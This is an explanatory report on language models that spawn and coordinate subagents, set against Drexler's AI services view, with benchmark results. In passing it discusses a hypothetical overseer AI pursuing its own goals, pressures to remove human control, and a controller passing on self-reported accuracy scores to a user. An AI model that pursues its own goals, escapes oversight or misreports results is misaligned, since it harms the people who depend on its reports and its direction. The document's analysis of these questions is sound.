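# Language models that spawn, direct and coordinate subagents on their own initiative

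## What does it mean for a language model to spawn subagents?

Some AI systems let a language model decide, partway through a task, to start further instances of a model, give each of them part of the work and combine the results. Developers call this spawning subagents, and coding tools and research assistants now do it routinely. For example, if a company asks such an assistant to compare five suppliers of cardboard boxes, the model may start one subagent for each supplier and write the comparison from their reports, even though nobody asked it to use subagents.

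### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text to predict the next word from the words before it. Anthropic's *Glossary* for developers who build on its Claude models calls this stage pretraining. Further training makes the model follow instructions and answer questions. Models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. UVA RC's *Terminology*, a University of Virginia guide, gives a rule of thumb of about 75 words per 100 tokens. Tokens are also the unit for usage limits and cost.

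A model alone can only produce text. To let it act, a developer supplies tools, such as a web search or a command that reads a file. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, sends the model a description of each tool along with the user's request. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that contains the tool's name and any details the tool needs. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. In Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding tool, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

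An agent repeats this step until the work is done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will work from, and sends it to the model. The model then either requests a tool call or writes a final message to the user, which ends the loop. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. Bolin sometimes uses "agent" for the harness alone, but here it means a language model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. "Decides" means that the model's output determines the next step, which a conventional program's code would fix in advance. The word implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

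A single agent could compare the box suppliers this way, one after another, but it might run out of room. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. Codex sends the conversation so far with every new request, so each page the agent opens stays in the prompt and takes up space. Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. The common remedy is to replace the old conversation with a shorter version. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the assistant Kimi, objects that such summaries lose detail and that the model's later reasoning suffers. Too much clutter in the conversation can also cause problems well before the window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that a conversation flooded with test logs and exploratory notes can become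 less reliable over time.

### A subagent begins as a tool call

Spawning moves some of that reading into another context window, and it needs nothing beyond the loop just described. Anthropic lists "spawn a subagent" among Claude's tools, along with reading a file and searching the web. The agent that divides the task is the lead agent (called the "orchestrator" in many papers and often the "main agent" or "parent" in company documentation). It writes a tool call containing a task description. The harness puts the description in a fresh context window and runs the same loop there. The new instance searches and reads until it has an answer. The harness then copies the new instance's last message into the lead agent's window as the result of the call.

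*How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) gives an example of one such exchange, a security review of proposed code. The call contains a sentence on what to review and focus on, the name of a reviewer role, and a list of two permitted tools, one for reading files and one for searching code. The reply is a couple of lines with two findings. Schmid observes that, for the lead agent, this is identical to a call that reads a file. In the supplier case, the task description might ask for one firm's current price per thousand boxes, minimum order and delivery time, with a link for each figure.

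So a new instance doesn't require a newly trained model, or even a different one. The lead agent and subagent can run on the same model and differ only in the text they work from, so a good deal depends on what the lead agent writes down. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers, the task description is the only content that passes from parent to subagent. The subagent also starts with its own system prompt (standing instructions that frame all its work), definitions of its tools and, in most cases, the project's file of general instructions. It does not receive the parent's conversation, tool results or system prompt. If the company mentioned early on that it cannot wait more than two weeks for a delivery, and the lead agent leaves this out of the task description, the subagent cannot take it into account. Claude Code offers an exception, the fork, which starts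 with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

Only the subagent's final message reaches the lead agent, not its searches or the pages it half read. In an invented but plausible example, the price lists, terms and customer reviews for each of five suppliers run to 60,000 words. That is about 80,000 tokens per supplier, or 400,000 in total. Five reports of 600 words add only about 4,000 tokens to the lead agent's context window. Someone still has to pay for the 400,000 tokens that the subagents read between them.

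The lead agent can start several subagents at once. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose harness runs subagents in parallel when the lead agent makes several spawning calls in one output, an arrangement known as fan-out. The developers instruct the lead agent to merge the subagents' reports by topic rather than summarize them one by one. Some harnesses use separate calls to start a subagent and to wait for its report, so the lead agent can do something else in between. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide to its programming interface, cautions that a completed "create" action does not mean that the subagent has finished its task.

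### Three ways to arrange the same job

Several model instances can work on the five suppliers even if no model decided to use more than one. Whether a model made that decision depends on how much a programmer settled in advance.

In a fixed pipeline, the programmer writes every step in advance. For example, a program might take a list of five names, ask a model the same questions about each, and pass the five answers to a final model call that writes a comparison. The first five calls can run at the same time, but no model can add or skip a step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such a system a workflow and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) uses the term deterministic orchestration for systems whose control flow fixes which agents to call before runtime, and finds it unsuitable when users' requests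 range over unpredictable subjects. Moonshot describes an employee who ran into the same limitation. She wanted Kimi to gather stock market news every day and wrote the procedure in Python as a chain of if-else statements. She stopped at line 100 because she noticed that she was coding a multi-agent system by hand.

With predefined roles, a programmer or user defines the types of subagent, and the model chooses which to call, how many times, and what task description to give each one. The box company might have set up a price researcher and a contract reader, each with its own instructions and tools. To handle the request, the lead agent might call the price researcher five times and the contract reader twice. The terminal coding agent mentioned above works similarly, with a code explorer that can read files but not change them, a planner, and a role for fetching web content. Anthropic's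 *Create custom subagents* explains that a role in Claude Code is a text file with a name, a description, instructions and, optionally, a list of tools and a choice of model. Claude delegates a task when it matches the role's description.

With runtime choice, the model decides how many subagents to use, what roles they have and what instructions they receive. It may find that two of the suppliers belong to the same parent company, give both to one subagent, and start another to look into import duties, which nobody had thought of when the work began. Anthropic's article describes a similar pattern, called "orchestrator-workers", and distinguishes it from ordinary parallel processing because the lead model determines the subtasks from the particular input. *SwarmBench* (2026), which studies how well language models perform as lead agents, defines an agent swarm partly by the fact that its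 set of subagents is not fixed before execution. Moonshot's launch note for Kimi K2.5 advertises a swarm "without any predefined subagents or workflow".

This report is about choices a model makes at runtime, but researchers do not always agree on what counts as one. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, separates static roles, which are specified before the task, from dynamic ones, and it counts picking collaborators from a pool of candidates as an early form of the dynamic kind. That classification suits an engineer who wants to know how flexible a system is. The pool matters more when the question is who designed the arrangement, because somebody wrote every candidate in it.

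In practice, both developers and the lead agent can shape a subagent's instructions. Claude Code comes with predefined roles, but one of them is a general-purpose subagent with no speciality, which the lead agent specifies almost entirely through its task description. Conversely, even a subagent that a model invents on the spot can start from a prompt partly written by people. *AOrchestra* (2026), which describes a system that automates the creation of subagents, includes the template from which each subagent starts. The lead agent's task fills one slot, and the system's developers wrote the fixed lines around it, including an instruction to finish at once when five or fewer steps remain.

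A spawning call in a log is also poor evidence of who decided to use subagents. In one example in OpenAI's guide, the developer tells the model to use two subagents, one for each set of release notes, and the model only makes the calls. Whether a model spawns subagents without being asked can also depend on a setting. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, at most of the setting's levels ChatGPT starts subagents when directly asked, while at the Ultra level it may also start them on its own initiative where parallel work would help.

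Scripts that the model writes are harder to classify. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude writes a program for the task, and the program then decides which subagent runs next. One sample request, similar to the supplier case, asks for a comparison of how three competitors handle a technical problem, with subagents reading each firm's public documentation in parallel. The script runs as a fixed pipeline, but the model wrote it after the request arrived. A user who likes the result can save the script as a command and reuse it later, when it differs from other fixed pipelines only in that no programmer wrote it. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes the feature as Claude writing its own harness, so the boundary between model and harness, which is clear in the simple loop, shifts too.

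### What the model has chosen

A composition is a set of model instances together with their roles, instructions, tools and lines of communication. A programmer sets the composition of a pipeline, whereas a model that spawns subagents sets it at runtime. *SwarmBench* has a notation for most of a composition, though not for the lines of communication. For each new subagent *hᵢ*, the lead agent specifies a role description *rᵢ*, an underlying model *mᵢ*, a set of tools *τᵢ* and a local context *cᵢ*, which holds the subtask. In the supplier comparison, each subagent reports only to the lead agent, but a different composition with the same members might let the contract reader send questions directly to the price researcher. A composition can also grow during the work, as when a report on one supplier leads to a new subagent for import duties.

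Agency here means pursuing a goal over time by choosing actions. A lead agent does this to some degree when it reads five reports, finds one thin and starts another subagent to fill the gap. Its choices include which agents make up the system.

Moonshot's staff trained the model behind Agent Swarm and gave it the means to start subagents, and a user set the goal, but none of them decided that there should be a subagent for import duties or what its instructions should be. Moonshot leaves out the human part when it advertises Agent Swarm as an organization that "isn't designed by humans. It designs itself." Still, the model's role is awkward for a claim drawn from Eric Drexler's account of advanced AI as a collection of services, that agents are products which people deliberately assemble. If the model chose the arrangement, it is unclear who designed it.

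## What does the AI services view say about who assembles agents?

The claim that people deliberately assemble agents draws on *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by Eric Drexler, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued against a picture of advanced AI that was common at the time, in which somebody builds a single general-purpose system that pursues goals in the world, improves itself and becomes far more capable than people. Such a system is usually called an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. Drexler thought that general ability could instead arrive as a growing collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

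### How a collection can have general ability

Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client can be a person or another program. Translation is his standard example. A translation system with extensive knowledge of chemistry and history would translate books on those subjects better, but it would still only convert text from one language to another.

The definition covers what a system does and leaves open how it works inside. A service might be one neural network, or a dozen other services behind a single interface. Drexler expects most high-level services to use narrower ones, so the same system is often both a provider and a client, and some services exist only to coordinate others. For example, the agent that compares cardboard box suppliers serves the company that asked for the comparison and is a client of the subagents that look up the prices.

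Drexler treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of services has that ability if it includes a service that can build new ones when no existing service can handle a request. No single member of the collection has to be good at everything, and the general capacity is "not itself a thing or an agent". Drexler compares this with a modern company, where chemists, engineers and financial managers together do work that none of them could do alone.

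### Agents as products

Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products" and denies that progress in AI depends on them. He argues that AI research consists of many loosely connected technical tasks, such as designing training algorithms, benchmarks and chips, and that none of them requires universal competence. Developers can therefore automate these tasks one by one with specialized tools. This process can eventually produce agents, just as it can produce translation systems.

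In a 2018 talk with the same title as the report, Drexler was asked when a service becomes an agent. He said there is no sharp definition, but he would use the word for a system that plans, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed toward goals. Self-driving cars fit this description, and so does a lead agent. Drexler does not object to agents that pursue a bounded task with bounded time and resources. He doubts the practical value of agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, although he thinks someone will probably build those too unless others prevent it.

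### The argument, step by step

The deliberate-assembly view adds something to this account. It can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are products of development, and they do not grow and reproduce as organisms do.
2. A collection of bounded services can supply general ability, so nobody needs a general-purpose agent in order to get it.
3. An agent comes into existence when services are combined into a system that plans and acts toward a goal.
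4. People choose which services go into the combination and how they fit together.
5. Therefore agents are products that people deliberately assemble, and they do not arise by themselves.

The first two premises remove a reason to think agents are inevitable. The conclusion then rests on premises 3 and 4, because an agent is a combination and people choose the combinations.

Drexler argues for the first two premises at length, and the third fits his description of how developers build systems from components. But he would allow exceptions to the conclusion. Although he sees deliberate assembly as the normal way to create an agent, he warns that interacting services may develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. He also sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems.

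Premise 4 is harder to find in the report. Drexler describes application developers who combine trainable components with earlier work, then train and revise the result. In 2019 those developers were people, but he did not expect them to keep doing all of this work themselves.

### Services that develop other services

Automating AI research is central to Drexler's model. He reasons that advances in AI will let people automate human tasks step by step, including the tasks of AI research. His list of development services includes interpreting what people ask for, suggesting implementations, building and testing systems, monitoring them in use and upgrading them.

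Researchers were already using automated search to design neural networks, and Drexler said in the talk that such methods had outperformed human designers. People still had to define the space of designs to search, and he expected such human insight to remain necessary for some time. The development services would themselves be built by development services, a regress Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite" because the services can help build one another's successors.

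He also describes how a system might find the right service for a task. He pictures a space of tasks in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile. A program could represent both tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and learn to place each task near the services that suit it. One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task vector *t* and a service vector *s*, it is

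(*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|).

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and usually close to 0 for two random vectors in a space with many dimensions. The program would compare the task with the available services and pass it to one that scores well. Drexler notes that the Chinese company Alibaba already used this type of fast search to recommend products, at a scale of billions of items and customers.

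Developers can wire a service into a system in advance, or the system can look for one while it runs. Drexler expects both. If the system finds nothing suitable, the task goes to a slower and more expensive service that can train a new system for it. For still broader problems, he imagines AI research systems that would delegate parts of the work to narrower services.

So the report already allows software to choose a combination of services at runtime. It includes an example of a system that learned to delegate, a translation model from 2017 in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks, called experts, out of a pool of thousands. People built the pool and the training process, but the experts came to specialize in different aspects of language during training, without anyone assigning their specialties. The experts were much simpler than subagents, since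 they were parts of one model and had no tools or goals.

### What is left for people to decide

Drexler expects human roles in AI development to shift over time from technical work to "general task description and performance evaluation". He distinguishes three forms of involvement. People who participate do some of the development work themselves, and may slow it down. People who give guidance set objectives and assess results. People who monitor watch for signs of danger, such as an unexpected capability or use of resources, so that someone can intervene. Drexler thinks participation in basic AI research can become optional while people continue to guide and monitor it from outside.

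He treats applications differently, because they affect the world directly. Developing many of them will require extensive human involvement, including finding out what people want. AI can also help with this. A model trained to predict human approval could suggest sensible defaults, and a system could ask people about a choice when it predicts that they will care but cannot confidently predict whether they would approve.

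Scott Alexander interpreted Drexler's report as leaving more of the building work to people. In his August 2019 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, he wrote that human researchers would still have to apply the insights of AI research services and build something new. He thought it might be possible to automate every part of the process, but that this would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. Drexler, however, presents nearly complete automation of AI research as the natural result of a trend, even though he expects people to keep directing it.

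Premise 4 therefore has two readings. On the strong reading, people choose each composition, including its members and their roles. On the weak reading, people choose the aims and limits, and software may choose the composition within them. Drexler's remarks on coordination, runtime matching and the changing role of developers favor the weak reading. In the supplier example, the company describes a task and judges the finished comparison, and nothing in Drexler's account requires the company to approve a separate subagent for import duties.

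Drexler's argument for keeping development separate from use does fit the strong reading better. He wants this separation partly because it lets developers test a stable product before they release it. They cannot have done so for a composition of agents first assembled mid-task, even if they tested the underlying model thoroughly.

### Would people stay in charge of the combinations?

Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler over several months before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) on the blog Thinking Complete. Ngo accepts that AI services may replace people in many jobs before anyone builds a single system with superhuman general ability. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

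Part of the problem is that some tasks are hard to divide into separate services. While writing the post, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepts modules but objects to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because systems that learn their own internal organization often perform better. But if the modules no longer have known tasks, calling them services explains much less, since one could also call each lobe of the human brain a service even though the whole is a person.

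Drexler has a partial answer in the translation model, whose experts learned to divide the labor without human instructions. He also argues that a system trained end to end can still be used for a bounded service. These replies support the idea that capable systems have specialized parts. They give less support to premise 4, because people don't choose a division of labor that emerges in training.

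In his most relevant objection, Ngo supposes that many bounded services exist and that developers train an "overseer" to combine them for arbitrary tasks. The overseer would need broad knowledge of the world, and it might have to plan and monitor work over long periods. If it also had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about whether such an overseer could compete. Like Ngo's overseer, today's lead agents combine other systems for tasks nobody listed in advance, though a request to compare box suppliers gives them a much narrower aim.

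Alexander was more sympathetic but had three doubts. Some problems, such as planning a defense against a nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from and seem to require general common sense. Agents might also be easier to train than services, for instance by practicing in simulated worlds. And thinking might be hard to separate from agency, because people constantly choose what to look at, what to read and whom to ask. Drexler's answer to the first doubt is that a service can do broad reasoning without being an agent. Alexander reached no firm conclusion on the other two. He expected eventual pressure to build more effective agents, and wrote that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

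The economic case for such pressure is older than Drexler's report. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen responds to the proposal that AI systems should only give advice, which people would then check and carry out. Gwern's first argument is that the human step limits speed. If that step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than 1/*h* times faster, so the faster the software becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. For a trading system in which a person accounts for half the delay, the limit is a factor of two.

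The division of work between chess players and computers changed in a similar way. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people chose among moves that the program suggested. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and the human contribution had shrunk largely to preparing openings.

Gwern's second argument is that agency makes a system better at thinking. An agent can do whatever an advisory tool can do by taking no action except to answer. When it helps, the agent can also choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside resources to use. This assumes that it has enough experience to learn when acting is useful. Drexler cites automated network design as an early development service, but Gwern cites it to show that systems improve when they make more of their own choices.

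Drexler replies by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. He agrees that competition will push people to hand over decisions where speed matters, as in missile defense and financial trading. Strategic decisions, he argues, are slower and have higher stakes. A system good enough to make them could instead offer people several excellent options, and senior decision makers have good reason to keep their authority. Ngo doubts that they would keep it for long. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, a company may see no reason to keep the executive, and may give the whole system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

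The reply is plausible for decisions about what a company or an army should try to achieve. It is a much weaker reason to expect people to keep control over how agents are assembled, because splitting a supplier comparison among five subagents looks like a tactical decision. If the company had to approve every split, the approval could easily take longer than the research. So Drexler could be right that people will keep setting the aims, even if Gwern is right that they will stop choosing how the work gets done.

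### Drexler on language models

Drexler wrote the report before language models became widely useful. When he returned to it in 2023, he thought his abstract model still fit, but he acknowledged that he had not anticipated how the technology would develop. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but a single general language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions.

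He had argued that putting broad abilities into a single system would add complexity for little benefit, and he now accepted that language models had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought. He still saw no good argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer than systems of agents with focused tasks.

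He also pointed out that general models are easy to specialize, through further training or just a prompt. In the 2019 report, filling a gap between services could mean training a new system, whereas a lead agent can create a specialist in import duties at runtime by writing a paragraph of instructions. This resembles development because it produces a new specialized service, but it happens during use, and no developer tests the specialist first.

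Drexler's later work puts more emphasis on roles. He uses the term "role architectures" for problem-solving systems in which AI systems, including language models, play diverse roles, and argues that such systems can be practical and safe. In the 2023 discussion, he expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. He thought flexible but fairly stable patterns of delegation matched developments at the time better than the flat collection of services he had described in 2019. In June 2025, he suggested in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist becomes a specialized role. A lead agent fits this description because it specializes in directing other agents.

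The AI services view doesn't require a person to assign every role. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 441*, presents Drexler's recent thinking as a move from singular systems to an ecology, and stresses the institutions needed to direct it. An institution can direct work without deciding who does each part, as most large companies do.

### The premise under strain

Runtime spawning fits the first three premises fairly well. People developed the model and the harness, a group of bounded subagents can do work that would overwhelm one agent, and the group exists because something combined its members. The difficulty is premise 4, that people choose which services to combine and how they fit together. In the supplier example, no person chose to add the subagent for import duties.

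A defender of the deliberate-assembly view could adopt the weak reading, on which people choose only the aims and limits. They would then have to conclude that people commission agents and set bounds on them, but do not necessarily assemble them. To keep the original conclusion, they would have to show that developers' and users' earlier choices about training, tools, permissions and the task settle enough of the composition to count as choosing it.

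## How does a language model choose and call other AI models as tools?

People usually decide in advance which models a lead agent may call. The subagents described so far could all run on the same model as the lead agent, but some lead agents pick from a pool of different models, which may specialize in different tasks or differ in ability and price. Researchers often call such a lead agent a controller. How much it decides depends on who chose the models in the pool and what information it has access to about them.

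### HuggingGPT's four stages

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early controller made by connecting ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. The controller's language models could only read and write text, but other models on the site could detect objects, draw pictures or turn text into speech.

In one example, a user supplies a photo of a person and asks for the person's pose, a new picture that combines this pose with a written description, and a spoken account of the image. In the first stage, task planning, ChatGPT turns the request into a list of tasks, each with a type, a number, its inputs and the numbers of any tasks that have to finish first. It lists six tasks here: detecting the pose, drawing the new picture, detecting objects, classifying the image, captioning it and producing the speech. The new picture depends on the pose,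 which hasn't been detected yet, so the plan contains a placeholder for the pose.

The second stage is model selection. Hugging Face has too many models to list in a prompt, so ordinary software first discards those of the wrong type, ranks the rest by number of downloads, and keeps the top few. ChatGPT reads each remaining candidate's identifier, description and some metadata, then returns one identifier and a reason for the choice, without trying out any of the candidates. A model's developers typically write its description, which may cover what the model does, how it works, which languages it supports and how it is licensed.

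In the third stage, execution, the harness runs the chosen models, in parallel when their tasks don't depend on each other. When the pose detector finishes, the harness replaces the placeholder with the detector's output and starts the picture generator. In the last stage, response generation, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the names of the chosen models and their outputs, and writes a reply to the user.

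This is close to the matching that Drexler imagined, with written descriptions instead of vectors. Most of the models it calls are not agents, though. A pose detector, for example, only converts an image into a set of positions.

Three experts judged the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, the chosen models ran successfully in about 94% of cases, and the experts considered the choice reasonable in 84%. The final answer satisfied the request only 63% of the time. These figures are for a controller from 2023. The experts checked whether a chosen model worked and suited the request but did not compare it with the other candidates, so it is unclear how often GPT-3.5 picked the best one.

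### Toolformer and AutoGPT

A month before HuggingGPT, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a fairly small language model to choose when to call any of five tools. Two of the tools were also language models, one for factual questions and one for translation. To make the training data, the researchers had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict. In testing, they allowed one call per input because the model might otherwise keep calling tools and never answer.

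AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, had a much more open-ended loop. A user gave it a goal, and a model such as GPT-4 broke the goal into smaller tasks and worked through them with tools. New Atlas compared it to a project manager that delegates steps to other AIs, but called it "janky".

Shen and colleagues explain why such loops were fragile. AutoGPT and similar programs generated one task at a time, which took a very large number of calls to the model, and a single bad step could send the program into an endless loop. AutoGPT did check whether each new task was appropriate, but it used the same kind of model to check, and the models of the time weren't designed for planning. HuggingGPT avoids the endless loop by writing the entire plan at once, but this commits it to the plan before it has seen any results. Shen and colleagues based their argument on the programs' design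 and did not test the rival programs, but Schick and colleagues had limited their own model because they also worried about endless loops.

### A subagent in four parts

Later systems kept the step-by-step decisions and put firm limits around them. In *AOrchestra*, the lead agent has only two possible actions, which are to delegate a task and to finish with an answer. It gets ten attempts, and each subagent gets 50 steps. Every delegation creates a new subagent Φ with four parts, similar to those in *SwarmBench*:

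Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*).

*I* is the instruction, which contains the goal and the criteria for success. *C* is the context, which is whatever the lead agent passes on from earlier work. *T* is the set of tools and *M* is the model. The subagent works from the instruction and context, and its tools and model determine what it can do. The lead agent fills in these parts again each time it delegates. It must supply an instruction and name a model from the developers' list, but naming specific tools is optional.

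One test question asks how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York have a visible hand. The exhibition was named after that year's zodiac animal. In its first call, the lead agent asked a subagent to identify the exhibition, find the figures and count the hands. As context, it added that 2015 was the Year of the Ram. It also suggested some catalog numbers in the instruction, but these belonged to unrelated drawings, so in the second call it warned against using them.

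The fifth subagent found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves before it ran out of time, and the lead agent copied this into the context for the sixth. By the seventh attempt, the lead agent's tentative answer was 11. It used three more subagents to check whether any other animal was hiding its hands, then correctly answered 11 on the tenth attempt. The run cost about $3.

In all nine calls, the lead agent named the same model and left out the list of tools. It had no choice of model in this run, because Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the lead agent, was the only model available for subagents. The lead agent varied only the instruction and the context between subagents.

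### Does choosing the model help?

*AOrchestra* reports results on three benchmarks. The researchers used all 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, which tests general assistants with questions like the one about the zodiac figures. They also sampled 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 100 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, which involve fixing real software. They compared the system with several other agents, each allowed 500 steps, the same total as ten subagents with 50 steps each.

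With Gemini 3 Flash throughout, AOrchestra solved 80% of the GAIA questions in a single run, against 66% for the best competitor. It also led on Terminal-Bench, by 53% to 34%, and on SWE-Bench, by 82% to 64%. Its advantage was less consistent with other models. With DeepSeek-V3.2 doing the work on SWE-Bench, a simple coding agent solved 84% of the tasks and AOrchestra 76%, even though AOrchestra still had Gemini as its lead agent. AOrchestra also cost 79 cents per GAIA question. A plain single agent running on Gemini cost 7 cents per question and solved 49% of them.

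Part of the gain seems to come from the lead agent choosing which context to pass on. In a small sample of 50 GAIA questions, subagents got 48 right with context the lead agent selected, 43 with no context, and 42 with everything the lead agent had.

The evidence on choosing models is less flattering. The researchers ran GAIA with one model for all subagents, and then with a mixed pool from which the lead agent could choose:

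| Models available for subagents | Questions solved | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash only | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 only | 71.5% | $0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 only | 67.9% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5 mini only | 67.3% | $0.28 |
| Mixed pool | 72.1% | $0.70 |
| Mixed pool, after revising the lead agent's instructions | 75.2% | $0.57 |

The lead agent solved fewer questions when it could choose which model to use than when it had to use Gemini 3 Flash every time. Its prompt contained a table of prices and advice to use cheap models for simple tasks and more capable ones for complex reasoning. But price was a poor guide to ability here, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost several times as much per token as Gemini and solved fewer questions.

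The last row shows results after another model rewrote the lead agent's instructions over five rounds, using records of earlier runs that included their scores and costs. The mixed pool was about 28% cheaper than Gemini alone but about five percentage points less accurate. Some developers would accept that trade, but a developer who cares only about accuracy and already knows which model is best would do better with that model alone.

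### Training a lead agent to choose

Developers can train the lead agent instead of rewriting its instructions. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards behavior that earned a higher score. The score rewarded correct answers, low cost and plans that the harness could carry out. The lead agent sets an intermediate goal, divides it into steps, assigns a model to each step and reads the results before it sets the next goal. Training changes only the lead agent, not the models it calls.

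These models appear in the prompt under anonymous names, with one ranking by intelligence and another by cost, so the lead agent can't rely on what it has read about a famous model. The basic set-up has two models, *model_a*, described as weaker and cheaper, and *model_b*, described as stronger and more expensive. In training, however, both were the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the published configuration, they differed in their context windows, which were 2,048 tokens for *model_a* and 4,096 for *model_b*. The researchers also counted each token from *model_b* as twice as expensive. The lead agent therefore learned to limit its use of a model described as stronger, but it did not learn to distinguish between two very different models.

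During training, the calling model learned to use *model_a* more for some tasks and less for others. The share of calls that went to *model_a* rose from 59% to 75% on a set of math problems and from 62% to 77% on GAIA. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it fell from 55% to 32%. Chores can involve long sequences of actions, so the larger context window may explain the drop.

One GAIA question, for example, concerns a portrait in the Metropolitan Museum and asks which of the churchmen who consecrated its subject as a bishop never became pope. The trained lead agent planned nine steps and gave seven of them, mostly searches and simple checks, to *model_a*. It used *model_b* to confirm that the consecration record belonged to the right man and to check the last remaining candidate. A baseline system reached the same answer in eleven steps and used *model_b* for seven of them.

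On seven benchmarks, the trained system beat the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points. It also got 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token, with tokens weighted by the declared costs. However, it scored only 20.5% on GAIA with the small Qwen models, and 45.7% when GPT-5 mini replaced them.

Liu and colleagues also changed the pool of models without retraining the lead agent. When they added a larger third model, their system's GAIA score rose to 23.1%, while the score of MasRouter, a competing system that also learns to assign models, fell from 15.1% to 8.5% when it chose among three models. In another test, they swapped in a model specialized in mathematics and gave separate rankings for general and mathematical ability. Their system again did better than the two competitors they tested. A lead agent that reads descriptions of the available models in its prompt can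 apparently use new ones, at least when the descriptions are accurate.

### What if the descriptions are wrong?

Descriptions of models are often partly promotional. Shen and colleagues list some that their controller could read, including one with the claim that FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, is "just better at everything" than the older T5. This gives a controller no way to tell when T5 would be enough, though it may help a person who already knows both models. In another of their examples, the controller justified its choice of a picture generator by writing that the model was capable of "generating high-quality images", a phrase it could have taken from a description.

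The controller can make the same mistake with results. After one model had picked out the names in a sentence, the controller told the user that the results were "very accurate" and cited scores of over 99% that came from that same model.

Suppose the company comparing box suppliers has a pool with two models for reading contracts. One has a glowing description but was trained almost entirely on English, and one supplier has sent its terms in Polish. If that model fails with an error message, the lead agent can try the other one, but if it returns a fluent summary with the wrong notice period, the error probably ends up in the comparison. The lead agent may never call the other model, which reads Polish well, if its description is modest. HuggingGPT's ranking by downloads has a similar effect, since a good new model with few downloads may not reach the controller.

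*E³-ORCH* does not test the lead agent with false rankings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the descriptions were accurate and stable, and that a model's behavior may vary with the subject, the prompt and the conditions of use. The lead agent presumably relies heavily on the rankings, because it has learned to act on them and can't infer anything about the models from their names. Swapping the two rankings would be an easy way to measure how much it relies on them.

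Records of a model's past runs are better evidence than descriptions of it, as the revised instructions in *AOrchestra* suggest. But they take time and money to collect, and they go out of date when a provider updates the model. They are also harder to get for models sold by other companies, which have the most reason to exaggerate in their descriptions.

### How much choice does a fixed pool leave?

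If a developer has approved every model and tool in the pool, the lead agent has relatively little left to decide about some parts of a subagent. With *m* models and *t* tools, there are *m* × 2<sup>*t*</sup> ways to combine one model with a set of tools. AOrchestra has five tools for GAIA, so a pool of four models would allow 4 × 32 = 128 combinations, few enough for a developer to test them all.

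A fixed pool of models limits what a subagent can do, but the lead agent still decides what each subagent is for, because the instruction and context don't come from a fixed list. In the run about the zodiac figures, the pool contained only one model, yet the lead agent wrote nine different assignments, including several that made sense only because of what earlier subagents had found.

In HuggingGPT, by contrast, the developers fixed the four stages and 24 types of task but did not pick the models individually. Thousands of people had published those models for their own reasons, and download counts determined which ones were listed in the prompt. So when ChatGPT passes a pose from one model to another, it may be combining models that nobody intended to work together.

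Developers who approve a short list of models, as AOrchestra's did, do part of the design. But this does not satisfy the strong reading of premise 4 in the deliberate-assembly view, because they choose only the possible members and let the lead agent assign the roles.

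## How does a model divide a task among subagents while it runs?

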